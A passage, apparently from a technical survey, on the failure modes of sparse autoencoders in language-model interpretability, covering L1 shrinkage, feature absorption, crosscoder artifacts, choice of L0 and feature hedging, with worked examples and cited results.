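With $\lambda = 0.4$, a feature of strength 1 produces a latent activation of 0.8. This reduction adds 0.04 to the squared error but takes 0.08 off the penalty, so the total loss falls. The penalty lowers every active latent by 0.2, and a feature of strength 0.15 comes out as 0. Weak features therefore lose a larger share of their strength than strong ones. Features of strength 1 and 0.25 come out as 0.8 and 0.05, so their ratio rises from 4 to 16.

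In *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* (2024), Wright and Sharkey traced part of the error in SAE reconstructions to shrinkage, and they reduced a trained SAE's squared error by 9% by modifying and fine-tuning it. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) measured shrinkage with a score that is 1 when the size of the reconstructions is unbiased and lower when they are too small. Standard SAEs scored below 1, and their scores fell further as the L1 penalty grew. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that shrinkage can also worsen an SAE's score when researchers run the language model on the reconstructions and measure how well it still predicts text.

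### Separating presence from strength

An SAE has to detect whether a feature is present and estimate how strong it is. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) explains why the ReLU makes it hard to do both well. A latent's pre-activation is high when its feature is present but can be slightly positive when the feature is absent. The ReLU lets these false positives through. Lowering the encoder's bias removes them, but it also lowers every correct activation.

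A gated SAE avoids this shrinkage by using one path to determine which latents are on and another to estimate their strengths, with the L1 penalty applied only to the first. JumpReLU, with its threshold $\theta$, and TopK have a similar effect with a single path because both leave the values they keep unchanged.

The table compares these rules on one input with four features, assuming that the feature directions are perpendicular and the encoder's pre-activations are exactly right.

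| True strength | L1 penalty, λ = 0.4 | JumpReLU, θ = 0.2 | TopK, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three rules miss the weakest feature, but only the L1 penalty changes the values that remain.

JumpReLU SAEs still need a penalty, because otherwise training could lower the thresholds until everything was on. Rajamanoharan and colleagues penalise L0 directly. For a single input, a tiny change in a threshold usually changes nothing, so the gradient is zero. Averaged over many inputs, however, the loss does change smoothly. Its gradient with respect to the threshold of latent $i$ is

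$$\left(\mathbb{E}\left[\,2\theta_i\, d_i \cdot (x - \hat{x}) \;\middle|\; \pi_i = \theta_i\right] - \lambda\right) p_i(\theta_i),$$

where $\pi_i$ is the pre-activation, $d_i$ is the latent's direction, and $p_i(\theta_i)$ is the density of pre-activations at the threshold. The expectation measures how much the latent helps reconstruction on inputs where it is only just on. If this is less than $\lambda$, the cost of one active latent, gradient descent raises the threshold. Training estimates the expression from the inputs that fall in a narrow window around $\theta_i$.

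On the language model Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations more accurately than gated SAEs at the same L0, and at least as accurately as TopK SAEs. Randomly chosen latents from all three were about equally interpretable.

### How much of the error is shrinkage?

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) tested whether shrinkage was the only problem with the L1 penalty by keeping each trained dictionary fixed and solving for the non-negative activations that gave the best reconstruction. This tended to raise the activations of ReLU SAEs trained with an L1 penalty, as expected, but not those of TopK SAEs. The correction closed only part of the gap in accuracy between the two, so the L1 SAEs' dictionaries were probably worse as well.

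*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) reports a similar test on a toy model that stored 22 features in eight dimensions. Correcting the strengths of the L1 SAE's latents raised them by 22.5% and closed 91.2% of its reconstruction gap, while the same correction changed the TopK SAE's latents by only 0.05%. Shrinkage therefore seems to explain most of the L1 SAE's error in this small model, though not in language models. But the L1 SAE's dictionary was also less complete. With about four latents active per input, it had a direction close to each of 77% of the features on average, while the TopK SAE's dictionary had one for all 22.

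Bal's results also show that good reconstruction is weak evidence of a good dictionary. Raising $k$ from 4 to 13 cut the TopK SAE's squared error from 0.0106 to 0.0003, but the share of features with a close match fell from 100% to 11%.

### Problems with the alternatives

TopK SAEs have no shrinkage, so researchers still choose them for studies such as *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), which examines reasoning in language models. But TopK allows the same number of latents for every input, regardless of its complexity. BatchTopK fixes only the average number of latents over a batch. With either method, too small a $k$ can mix features together.

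Selection by rank can also leave latents unused, because a latent that stops being selected receives no gradient from the reconstruction error and may never recover. TopK SAEs usually have an additional loss to revive such latents. A latent can also closely match a feature's direction but never fire when the feature is present. Bal found this for 17 of the 22 features in one poorly trained TopK SAE and for two in a well-trained one. Bal attributes some of these failures to competition from other latents that rank higher.

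JumpReLU and TopK SAEs also have more latents that fire on over 10% of tokens than gated SAEs do. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that these high-frequency latents tend to be less interpretable, but that they made up less than 0.06% of the latents in an SAE with about 131,000.

*Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (Lu, Zhu et al., 2025) describes a more general trade-off. The L1 penalty is relatively easy to minimise, but the resulting code may use more active latents than necessary for a given reconstruction error. Penalties that approximate L0 more closely, such as the sum of $\log(|z_j| + \epsilon)$ over the latents $z_j$, can give sparser codes but may trap training in poor solutions.

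### Feature absorption

All of these methods reward an SAE for using fewer latents, which can cause a different error when one feature implies another. The word "short" starts with S, so any input with the feature "short" also has the feature "starts with S". Let $s$ be the direction of "short" and $g$ the direction of "starts with S". If these are perpendicular unit vectors and both features are present with strength 1, the activation vector for "short" is $g + s$.

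A faithful code turns on one latent for each feature, which gives an L0 of 2 and an L1 norm of 2. But if the dictionary contains the merged direction $(g+s)/\sqrt2$, a single latent with the value $\sqrt2$ reconstructs the same vector, with an L0 of 1 and an L1 norm of about 1.41. The dictionary still keeps a latent for $g$, because other words starting with S need it. That latent has to stay off for "short", even though "short" starts with S, because it would add a second copy of $g$ and make the reconstruction inaccurate.

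Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, call this feature absorption and prove that an SAE can reach it gradually without any loss of accuracy. Let $\delta$ be the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1. The encoder uses the direction $g - \delta s$ for the general latent and $s$ for the specific one. The decoder uses $g$ and $s + \delta g$. For "short", the latents are $1 - \delta$ and 1, and the reconstruction is

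$$(1-\delta)\,g + (s + \delta g) = g + s .$$

This is exact for every $\delta$, but the L1 penalty is $2 - \delta$, so gradient descent pushes toward more absorption at every step. The penalty falls to 1 because the merged direction can grow longer in the proof. If all directions must have length 1, the penalty is $1 - \delta + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which still falls steadily, from 2 to 1.41.

The uniqueness theorems do not rule out this solution. They assume that the data contains varied examples of every combination of features, but "short" never occurs without "starts with S".

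Chanin and colleagues confirmed the cause with a toy SAE that had four latents for four perpendicular features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When one specific feature could occur only together with a more general one, the SAE merged their directions, and the latent for the general feature stopped firing whenever the specific feature was present. The two features that remained independent were unaffected.

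Absorption can also be partial. When the strength of the general feature varied, its latent fired at 0.22 instead of 1 alongside the specific one, and did not fire when the general feature was weaker than usual. In a setup where the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time, the general latent fired at 0.67 when both features were present.

### The first-letter experiments

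To look for absorption in a language model, Chanin and colleagues needed a feature whose correct value they knew for every input, so they chose the first letter of a word. They prompted Gemma 2 2B for the first letter of words and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict the letter from the model's activations. For each letter, they found the SAE latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's.

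These latents looked like first-letter detectors, but none of the SAEs matched the probe. In SAEs with a low L0, the latents rarely fired on words with the wrong first letter but missed many with the right one. Latents in SAEs with a high L0 missed fewer words but made more false detections.

One latent in the fourth layer fired on most words starting with S but not on "short". A second latent, which normally seemed to detect only "short" and its variants, fired instead. The second latent's direction was about a fifth as similar to the "starts with S" probe as the first's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the probe's direction.

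The researchers then checked whether the model used this contribution. Removing the "short" latent reduced the model's preference for the answer "S" far more than removing any other latent. Once they had taken the probe's direction out of this latent, removing the latent no longer had a significant effect. The model was therefore using the "starts with S" direction on this word, even though the SAE's "starts with S" latent was off.

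To measure how common absorption is, the team counted words for which the probe was right, none of the main latents for the letter fired, and one other latent partly aligned with the probe had by far the largest effect on the answer. Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, and it was more common in wider and sparser ones. Their count is probably too low, because it leaves out cases where the main latent fires weakly or several latents share the absorbed feature. It also covers only the first 18 of the model's layers, because by later layers the model has already moved information about the letter to another position in the text.

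The effect of width seems to conflict with Peng, Kleinberg and Garg's finding that their largest SAEs recovered general features best. The two may be compatible, because an SAE with absorption still has the general direction in its dictionary, but the latent for that direction doesn't always fire when it should.

Absorption differs from feature splitting, in which a wider SAE replaces one latent with several narrower ones. For example, Chanin and colleagues found separate latents for words starting with a capital L and a lowercase L. Each was easy to understand, and together they covered the feature. With absorption, the general latent fails to fire on a seemingly arbitrary set of inputs that have the feature, and an analyst who looks only at the examples on which it fires will not see these exceptions.

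### Attempts to prevent absorption

Matryoshka SAEs contain nested dictionaries, each of which must reconstruct the activations on its own. A small inner dictionary may have no room for a "short" latent, so its "starts with S" latent has to fire on "short" as well. However, *Feature Hedging* (2025) found that these narrow inner dictionaries are more prone to hedging, in which an SAE with too few latents mixes correlated features. Adjusting how much each level counts in the loss gives a better balance between absorption and hedging but eliminates neither.

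*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds the hierarchy into the SAE. It assigns latents to parents and lets a latent fire only if its parent does. This rules out full absorption between a parent and its child, because a "short" latent whose parent is "starts with S" cannot fire without it. The method periodically moves unused latents to new parents during training.

Two latents can fire together without being related. Cao and colleagues describe a latent for times, such as "weekdays" and "morning", that also fired faintly on political words. Under the usual test, which checks whether latents fire together, it counted as the parent of a latent for words such as "Republican". They therefore also train each level of the tree, together with the levels above it, to reconstruct the activations, so that a parent has to contribute to its child's meaning. In their tests, Tree SAEs matched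 or outperformed TopK and Matryoshka SAEs on absorption.

A tree still gives each latent only one parent. The word "short" starts with S and is also an adjective, but neither feature implies the other, so the tree can protect only one of them from being absorbed. The hierarchy is also partly forced, because the SAE does not allow a child to fire without its parent. The fact that a child never fires alone is therefore not evidence about the language model.

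### Concepts that seem unique to one model

A sparsity penalty can also lead to false conclusions about how training changed a model. Developers usually turn a base model, which only continues text, into a chat model by fine-tuning it on conversations. To see what the fine-tuning added, Lindsey and co-workers introduced the crosscoder in 2024, an SAE trained on the activations of both models at once. Each latent $j$ has one activation, $f_j$, but two directions, $d_j^{\text{base}}$ and $d_j^{\text{chat}}$, one for reconstructing each model's activations.

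If a latent's base direction has a length near zero, it contributes nothing to the base model's reconstruction, which suggests that the concept is new. The usual score is

$$\Delta_j = \frac12\left(1 + \frac{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\| - \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max\left(\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|, \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|\right)}\right).$$

A score of 0.5 means the directions are equally long. Researchers call latents with scores of at least 0.9 "chat-only", and Lindsey and colleagues found many such latents.

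Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that the L1 penalty can produce this label for concepts that both models have. In a crosscoder the penalty is proportional to

$$\sum_j f_j\left(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|\right).$$

One error it causes is complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.25 in the base model. Its true score is 0.875, below the cut-off. Under the simple L1 loss from the start of this section, with $\lambda = 0.4$, the strengths shrink to 0.8 and 0.05, and the score rises to 0.97. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the base direction shrinks to zero.

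The other error is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder represents a shared concept with separate latents for the two models. Suppose the concept has strength 1 and a direction of length 1 in both models. One shared latent has an L1 penalty of $1 + 1 = 2$. Two separate latents, each with one direction set to zero, also have a total penalty of 2 and reconstruct the activations equally well. In an ordinary SAE trained on the two activation vectors joined end to end, the L1 penalty would favor the shared latent, because its direction would have length $\sqrt{2}$, giving a penalty of about 1.41 instead of 2.

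Separate latents can even reduce the number of latents needed. If the concept is sometimes active in both models and sometimes in only one, a faithful crosscoder needs three latents: one for both models, one for the chat model alone and one for the base model alone. Two separate latents, one for each model, can cover all three cases with the same L1 penalty. BatchTopK favors the shared latent, because when the concept is active in both models, a shared latent counts as one active latent and separate latents count as two.

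### Latent Scaling

To find the mislabelled latents, Minder and colleagues tested whether a chat-only latent also helps to explain the base model's activations. Their method, Latent Scaling, finds the multiple of the latent that fits those activations best:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \left\|\beta f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}(x_i)\right\|^2 ,$$

where $h^{\text{base}}(x_i)$ is the base model's activation vector for input $x_i$. They calculate $\beta_j^{\text{chat}}$ in the same way and divide the first number by the second. A ratio near 0 means that the concept is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means that it is equally present in both. In the simplest case, where latents and concepts are either on or off, $\beta$ is the concept's strength multiplied by the probability that it is present when the latent fires.

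Repeating the calculation separately on the reconstruction of the base model's activations and on the reconstruction error shows which problem occurred. After complete shrinkage, the concept appears in the error because the reconstruction leaves it out. After latent decoupling, the concept appears in the reconstruction because other latents reconstruct it.

Minder and colleagues trained L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. Both had 73,728 latents and an L0 of about 100, and their reconstructions explained similar shares of the variance in the activations, 84.6% for L1 and 87.6% for BatchTopK. But 3,176 of the L1 crosscoder's latents appeared to be chat-only, compared with 134 of the BatchTopK crosscoder's. They counted a chat-only latent as false if Latent Scaling gave it a ratio above 0.6. By this standard, 2,132 of the L1 latents were false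 and only one of the BatchTopK latents was. The researchers found the same pattern in other pairs of models, including two in which an already fine-tuned model was trained further in medicine or reasoning.

| Model after fine-tuning | L1: labelled as new | L1: false | BatchTopK: labelled as new | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 (1%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 (13%) |
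| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 (12%) |
| Gemma 2 2B, medicine | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

The other 1,044 chat-only latents in the L1 crosscoder for Gemma are not all new concepts, since a ratio just below 0.6 still indicates a large overlap. With a stricter limit of 0.2, Minder and colleagues counted 13 latents in the L1 crosscoder and 301 in the BatchTopK one. Since 301 is more than 134, the usual score also missed some chat-specific latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder.

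An intervention showed that the labels matter. It added the contributions of selected latents to the base model's activations, ran the rest of the chat model on the result, and measured how much closer this brought the predictions to those of the real chat model. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the higher-scoring half of the top 3,176 latents closed 50% of the gap at the start of a response, while the other half closed only 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the higher-scoring half did no better than the lower-scoring half. But when the L1 latents were ranked by Latent Scaling instead, the top half did nearly as well as in the BatchTopK crosscoder. The L1 crosscoder had captured much of what changed in the chat model, but its scores ranked the wrong latents highest.

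### Do better objectives solve the problem?

Researchers have since designed objectives that reduce these faults, which suggests that the faults are evidence against particular penalties more than against sparse decomposition itself.

This reply is convincing for shrinkage. The formula shows that the L1 term causes shrinkage, and gated, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs largely avoid it while remaining sparse.

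The reply also works fairly well for crosscoders, although BatchTopK has its own bias. It ranks latents by their combined contribution to both models, so a shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model ranks above one that reduces it by 1 in the chat model alone. When Minder and colleagues removed this bias, the crosscoder had more chat-only latents but also more decoupling, and the number of genuinely chat-specific latents did not rise. Neither version can show whether fine-tuning created a concept or only changed when the model uses an existing one. Over whole responses, each crosscoder's reconstruction error also contained at least as much information about chat behaviour as its reconstruction of the chat model's activations.

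The reply is weakest for absorption, which does not depend on the L1 penalty. Most of the SAEs in the first-letter experiments used JumpReLU, and Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in TopK SAEs. They also tested a toy BatchTopK SAE with no L1 penalty, setting $k$ to 2 although the inputs had 2.14 active features on average. A faithful code therefore slightly exceeded the limit, while full absorption reduced the average to 1.90. This test does not show that absorption would occur with a higher limit. But SAEs trained on language models always leave some error, and a latent freed by absorption can be used to reduce it.

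Absorption is therefore a problem for any method that treats the code with the fewest active latents as the most faithful. Matryoshka and Tree SAEs reduce absorption while remaining sparse, so absorption does not rule out sparse decomposition altogether. But they do this by adding assumptions about how features are organised, and those assumptions can also be wrong.

Researchers could detect these faults only because they could compare the SAE with something else, such as a toy model with known features, the spelling of words or a second language model. Many of the features that matter most can't be checked this way. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* gives the example of a latent that seems to track deception. If a more specific latent has absorbed some kinds of deception, the general one will not activate on them, and an analyst without a reliable list of deceptive outputs could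 not tell.

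## Choosing how many features may be active

Absorption occurs when one feature implies another, but features that merely tend to occur together can also distort an SAE's dictionary if the SAE is allowed too few latents per input. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) argues that the data determine a correct L0, and that an SAE trained at any other value learns wrong directions. The paper calls this value the true L0, which is the average number of features actually active per input. Researchers usually treat L0 as a free setting. They train SAEs at several values, plot reconstruction error against L0, and prefer the design with the lower curve. In these plots, lowering L0 appears to reduce accuracy somewhat without changing the latents' directions.

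### Why a tight limit favours wrong directions

In a simple example, two features have perpendicular directions $f_1$ and $f_0$ of length 1. Every input contains $f_1$ at strength 1, and a fraction $q$ of inputs also contain $f_0$ at strength 1. The true average L0 is $1 + q$, but the SAE can use only one latent per input. If its latents have the correct directions, it reconstructs only one of the two features in each combined input. Its squared error is 1 on those inputs and $q$ on average.

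Now tilt the $f_1$ latent by an angle $\theta$ towards $f_0$, so that its direction is $\cos\theta\, f_1 + \sin\theta\, f_0$. The best reconstruction from a single direction is the input's projection onto it. For $f_1$ alone, this leaves an error of $\sin^2\theta$. For $f_1 + f_0$, it leaves $2 - (\cos\theta + \sin\theta)^2 = 1 - \sin 2\theta$. The expected error is therefore

$$E(\theta) = (1-q)\sin^2\theta + q\,(1 - \sin 2\theta).$$

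With $q = 0.2$, the error falls from 0.20 at $\theta = 0$ to about 0.153 at $\theta \approx 13°$, so training moves the latent toward the wrong direction. The slope at $\theta = 0$ is $-2q$, which is negative however rarely the two features occur together. If the other latent can move too, the error can reach zero. The directions $f_1$ and $(f_1+f_0)/\sqrt2$ reconstruct both kinds of input exactly with one latent each, but neither is $f_0$.

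Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove a more general version for any number of perpendicular features. If some inputs have more active features than the SAE is allowed to use, a small tilt away from the correct dictionary lowers the expected error. Training will therefore move away from the correct dictionary even if it starts there. The proof assumes a TopK SAE with no biases, whose encoder and decoder share the same directions.

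### Too low and too high

They tested this on a toy model with five features, each present on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 was 2. One feature, $f_0$, was positively correlated with the other four, which were not correlated with each other. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five features perfectly. When they set the L0 to 1.8 and started training from the correct dictionary, the SAE mixed some of $f_0$ into each of the other four latents. When $f_0$ was negatively correlated with the others, the SAE mixed in a negative amount of it instead. With no correlation, there was no mixing.

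The proof implies a different pattern, in which features mix whenever they occur together, even if they are independent, and the mixing is always positive. The difference probably arises because the trained SAEs had biases. A bias can supply the average amount of a missing feature, so mixing that feature into a latent helps only if the feature is more or less common than usual when the latent fires. Negative mixing could be widespread in language models, because most concepts rarely appear together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a negative amount of "Harry Potter".

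A larger toy model had 50 features and a true L0 of 11. An SAE with 50 latents and an L0 of 11 again recovered every feature. With an L0 of 5, every latent mixed features, and the latents for the most common features were the worst. With an L0 of 18, many latents were still correct, but others mixed several features.

Too high an L0 does harm for a different reason. The online post *l0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* suggests that spare latents allow several ways to reconstruct the inputs perfectly, so training can settle on a wrong one. In the post's toy model, which had 20 features and a true L0 of about 5, an L0 of 6 slightly damaged some latents, and an L0 of 8 broke most of them. Training on two reconstruction losses, one with four active latents and one with eight, recovered all 20 features when the second loss had 20 times the weight of the first.

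Starting with an L0 that is too low is harder to repair than starting with one that is too high. In the 50-feature model, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso began training at the wrong L0, moved it steadily to 11 over 25,000 steps, and trained for another 5,000. An SAE that started at 20 still learned the correct features, but one that started at 2 kept many wrong ones. The researchers think this is because a low limit rewards particular mixtures of features, which are then hard for gradient descent to undo, while a high limit does not.

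### Reconstruction plots can reject the right answer

At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE in the 50-feature model had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true dictionary. The trained SAE reconstructed better at every L0 below 11, even at an L0 of 1, where its latents were almost unrelated to the features. The post *the sparsity vs reconstruction tradeoff illusion* points out that a paper comparing designs in the usual way would conclude that the true dictionary was clearly inferior.

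Above the true L0, the plots can't be used to distinguish correct dictionaries from incorrect ones, because both can reconstruct the inputs with almost no error.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, compared several SAE designs on more realistic artificial data with 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions and a true L0 of 34. Some of the features are correlated or arranged in hierarchies. Matching pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next, reconstructed the data best, but their latents matched the features poorly. Matryoshka SAEs had the best latents despite reconstructing the data poorly. Packing the features into fewer dimensions improved the matching pursuit SAEs' reconstructions but made their latents worse, which suggests that these SAEs were using accidental overlaps between directions.

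### Looking for the true L0 in language models

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model's activations, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for signs of mixing in the dictionary itself. If many latents contain some of the same feature, their directions partly align. Decoder pairwise cosine similarity measures this as the average absolute cosine over all pairs of the $h$ directions:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{h(h-1)} \sum_{i<j} |\cos(d_i, d_j)| .$$

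Suppose the true features are perpendicular, and two latents also contain amounts $\gamma_i$ and $\gamma_j$ of a shared feature. The cosine between the two latents is then $\gamma_i\gamma_j$ instead of zero. In the 50-feature model, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at the true L0 of 11, and it was still lowest near 11 when the features had to share 40 dimensions.

The researchers then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on one layer each of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In both models, $c_{\text{dec}}$ rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. They also ran more than 100 sparse probing tasks, which measure how well a few latents can identify labelled concepts in text. Performance peaked near the same L0. This agreement is good evidence that much lower L0 values damage the SAEs, because probing uses human labels and $c_{\text{dec}}$ does not. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*,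 Chanin (2026) audited six measures of SAE quality and found sparse probing the most reliable, with results varying by only about 0.2% across repeated runs on the same SAE. However, it still did not distinguish well between SAEs of similar design.

By this standard, most published SAEs are too sparse. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B should have an L0 of 200 to 250, but most of the open-source SAEs they checked were below 100. If many of the latents in these SAEs are mixtures, adding one to a model's activations to steer its behaviour would promote several concepts and suppress others. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that this explains some disappointing steering results, but they did not test it.

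They report that in one Gemma layer, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was nearly flat over a wide range above the bend, so it is better at ruling out values that are too low than at finding the best one. It also tracked probing performance less well at high L0. They recommend using it alongside other tests, and consider it most useful where no labelled data exist, as with models of biology or chemistry. They tested only a few layers and assumed that features are directions.

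The correct L0 also depends on the number of latents. When the researchers trained SAEs with only 25 latents on the 50-feature model, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at an L0 near 7.6, which is how many of the 25 most common features are active on average. An L0 of 200 is therefore an estimate for SAEs of a certain width, and does not mean that a language model uses 200 concepts per token.

Different measures can also favour different values of L0. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained SAEs on the *SynthSAEBench* data and scored how closely their directions matched the true ones. TopK SAEs scored 0.644 with 20 active latents and 0.825 with 100, although 100 is much further from the true L0 of 34. The three other designs tested also did better at 100. This supports the view that too low an L0 is worse than too high a one, but the score does not measure whether the latents fire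 at the right times. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found on the same data that raising L0 made latents miss fewer occurrences of their features but fire more often when the features were absent. On the F1 score, which reflects both errors, no design exceeded about 0.88 at any L0. Simple classifiers trained with the correct labels averaged 0.97, so the activations contained information that the SAEs did not extract at any L0.

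### Why JumpReLU can settle near the true value

In the 50-feature model, the L0 of a JumpReLU SAE stayed near 11 over a wide range of penalties on active latents, though one would expect it to fall steadily as the penalty rises. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute this to the training method, a version of JumpReLU developed at Anthropic.

The toy data probably contributed too. Each feature has a strength close to 1 when present and exactly 0 when absent. Turning off the latent for a present feature adds about 1 to the squared error, while turning on a latent for an absent feature barely reduces it. With a penalty of $\lambda$ for each active latent, a wide range of $\lambda$ values between 0 and 1 therefore leads to the same choice of latents.

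This suggests testing real activations by raising the penalty in small steps and checking whether L0 levels off. L0 should plateau if features are clearly either on or off, and fall smoothly if activations have no such structure. A plateau would be evidence that the data, not the penalty, determines how many latents are active. The absence of a plateau would be harder to interpret, because real features that are often weak could blur the boundary between on and off. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso show the plateau only in the toy model, where features varied in strength by only about 0.15 around their average.

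### When the dictionary has too few latents

The formula for the tilted latent also applies to an SAE with only one latent. *Feature Hedging* studied this case with two features, the rarer of which occurred on 20% of the inputs containing the other and never without it. The single latent contained about a quarter as much of the rarer feature as of the more common one. The formula gives nearly the same ratio, $\tan 13° \approx 0.23$.

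This is the same feature hedging that affects the narrow inner dictionaries of Matryoshka SAEs. Reconstruction error causes it, and a stronger sparsity penalty usually does not help. In the example above, the rarer feature never appears alone, so mixing some of it into the latent doesn't make the latent fire more often, and an L1 penalty does not remove it. The penalty also fails when the features are negatively correlated. It can work when they are weakly and positively correlated, because the mixed latent then sometimes fires on the second feature alone, which increases the penalty.

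Adding a second latent removed the mixing in both correlated cases. But when one feature implies the other, a second latent leads to absorption instead. Widening an SAE therefore reduces hedging but increases absorption.

To measure hedging in language models, the researchers added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. They checked how far the old latents' directions had moved along the new ones, compared with a copy of the SAE trained on the same text without the new latents. If an old latent had contained part of a feature that now has its own latent, it should lose that part. In one SAE, a new latent responded to links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most of the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an attribute used in such links.

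On Gemma 2 2B, hedging was much worse in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but still present at 65,536. A very low L0 made it slightly worse in BatchTopK SAEs, but width mattered far more. A correct L0 does not remove hedging. In the experiment with 25 latents for 50 features, the latents were cleanest near an L0 of 7.6 but still contained parts of the features that had no latent.

### Choosing by description length

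If neither low error nor low L0 identifies the right SAE, another option is to judge how concisely it describes the activations. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, imagine sending a model's activations to someone who already has the dictionary. For each active latent, the message must state which one it is and how strong it is. With $D$ latents and $B$ bits for each strength, the length is at most about

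$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

bits per token. A larger dictionary may lower L0, but identifying each latent then takes more bits. The proposal is to choose the SAE with the shortest description among those that meet a given error limit.

For an SAE trained on GPT-2 with 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65, the formula gives 1,405 bits at 7 bits per strength. Sending GPT-2's 768 activations directly would take 5,376 bits. A dictionary with one entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens would have an L0 of 1 and take about 2,006 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for this dictionary, but they appear to have multiplied the two terms in the brackets instead of adding them. The SAE has the shortest description of the three, though by a much smaller margin than their figure implies, and it is the only one that loses information.

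They also trained SAEs of different widths on images of handwritten digits and compared those with the same reconstruction error. Narrow SAEs with a high L0 learned small fragments, and wide SAEs with a low L0 learned nearly whole digits. An SAE between these extremes gave the shortest description, and its latents resembled pen strokes that several digits could share.

Description length can also favour a less sparse code. Suppose two independent features are each present on 10% of inputs. With one latent for each, L0 is 0.2. Adding a third latent for inputs with both features, and keeping the other two off on those inputs, lowers L0 to 0.19. But stating which latents are on takes an average of 0.94 bits with two latents and 0.95 with three. If the features, each still present on 10% of inputs, occurred together on 5%, the three latents would need only 0.86 bits, so adding the third would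 shorten the description.

*Structuring Sparsity* uses the method to compare ordinary SAEs with a design that turns on small groups of directions together, which suits features such as angles. On a vision model's activations, the grouped design needed fewer bits for the same error, and groups of two to four directions worked best.

Description length has drawbacks as a way to set L0, though. It requires many SAEs with nearly equal errors, and training them takes a lot of compute. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso add that it cannot select an L0 for a fixed width, because changing L0 alone also changes the error. The analyst must also choose the error limit, and a loose limit can bring back the mixing problem. With $q = 0.2$, an analyst who accepts an error of 0.16 could choose the tilted latent, which sends one strength per input, over the correct code, which sends 1.2 on average.

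### One L0 for every latent and every input

The true L0 is an average, and individual inputs can have many more or fewer active features. In the five-feature model, about 32% of inputs would have more than two active features if the features were independent. A TopK SAE with $k = 2$ could not represent every active feature on those inputs, so the proof implies pressure to mix features even though $k$ equals the true L0. Raising $k$ to 5 would remove that pressure but leave spare latents on most inputs. BatchTopK avoids both problems by letting the number of active latents vary between inputs in a batch.

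BatchTopK still applies the same threshold to every latent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for mixed latents in Gemma 2 2B by projecting activations onto the latents' directions, because mixed latents should have larger projections, both positive and negative, on arbitrary inputs. The projections spread widely around zero at L0 values of 10 and 2,000, and much less at 200. At 750, most were even closer to zero than at 200, but a separate group was large and positive. The researchers suspect that 750 is too high for some latents and too low for others. JumpReLU, which learns a threshold for each latent, did better than BatchTopK on sparse probing at high L0, as would be expected if they are right.

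The right number of active features may also change over the course of a text. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) estimated the intrinsic dimension of two language models' activations, which is roughly the number of independent ways in which they vary. It rose steadily with a token's position in the text, while the dimension of an artificial signal whose statistics did not change with position stayed nearly constant. Standard SAEs treat every position alike, so they assume that the number of active features does not depend on how much text came before. The paper also proves that if an SAE may use no more latents than the local dimension, it must use different latents for some neighbouring points to be accurate. Intrinsic dimension is only a rough guide to the number of active features, but its growth makes a constant L0 hard to justify.

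Some newer designs choose the number of active latents separately for each input. *AdaptiveK* (2025) uses a linear probe to estimate a text's complexity from its activations, and allows more latents for more complex texts, within preset limits. *SoftSAE* (2026) learns to choose the number during training, using a smooth version of the TopK rule. Both can still mix features if they allow too few latents, and low reconstruction error does not rule this out.

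## What happens to signals that are always on

Whatever the L0, sparse coding rests on the assumption that each feature is absent from most inputs, but some signals that a language model tracks are always present. For example, every token has a position in its sentence, and predicting when a full stop is due requires information about that position. An SAE must either keep latents active for these dense signals on every token or leave them out of its reconstruction.

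### Opposed pairs

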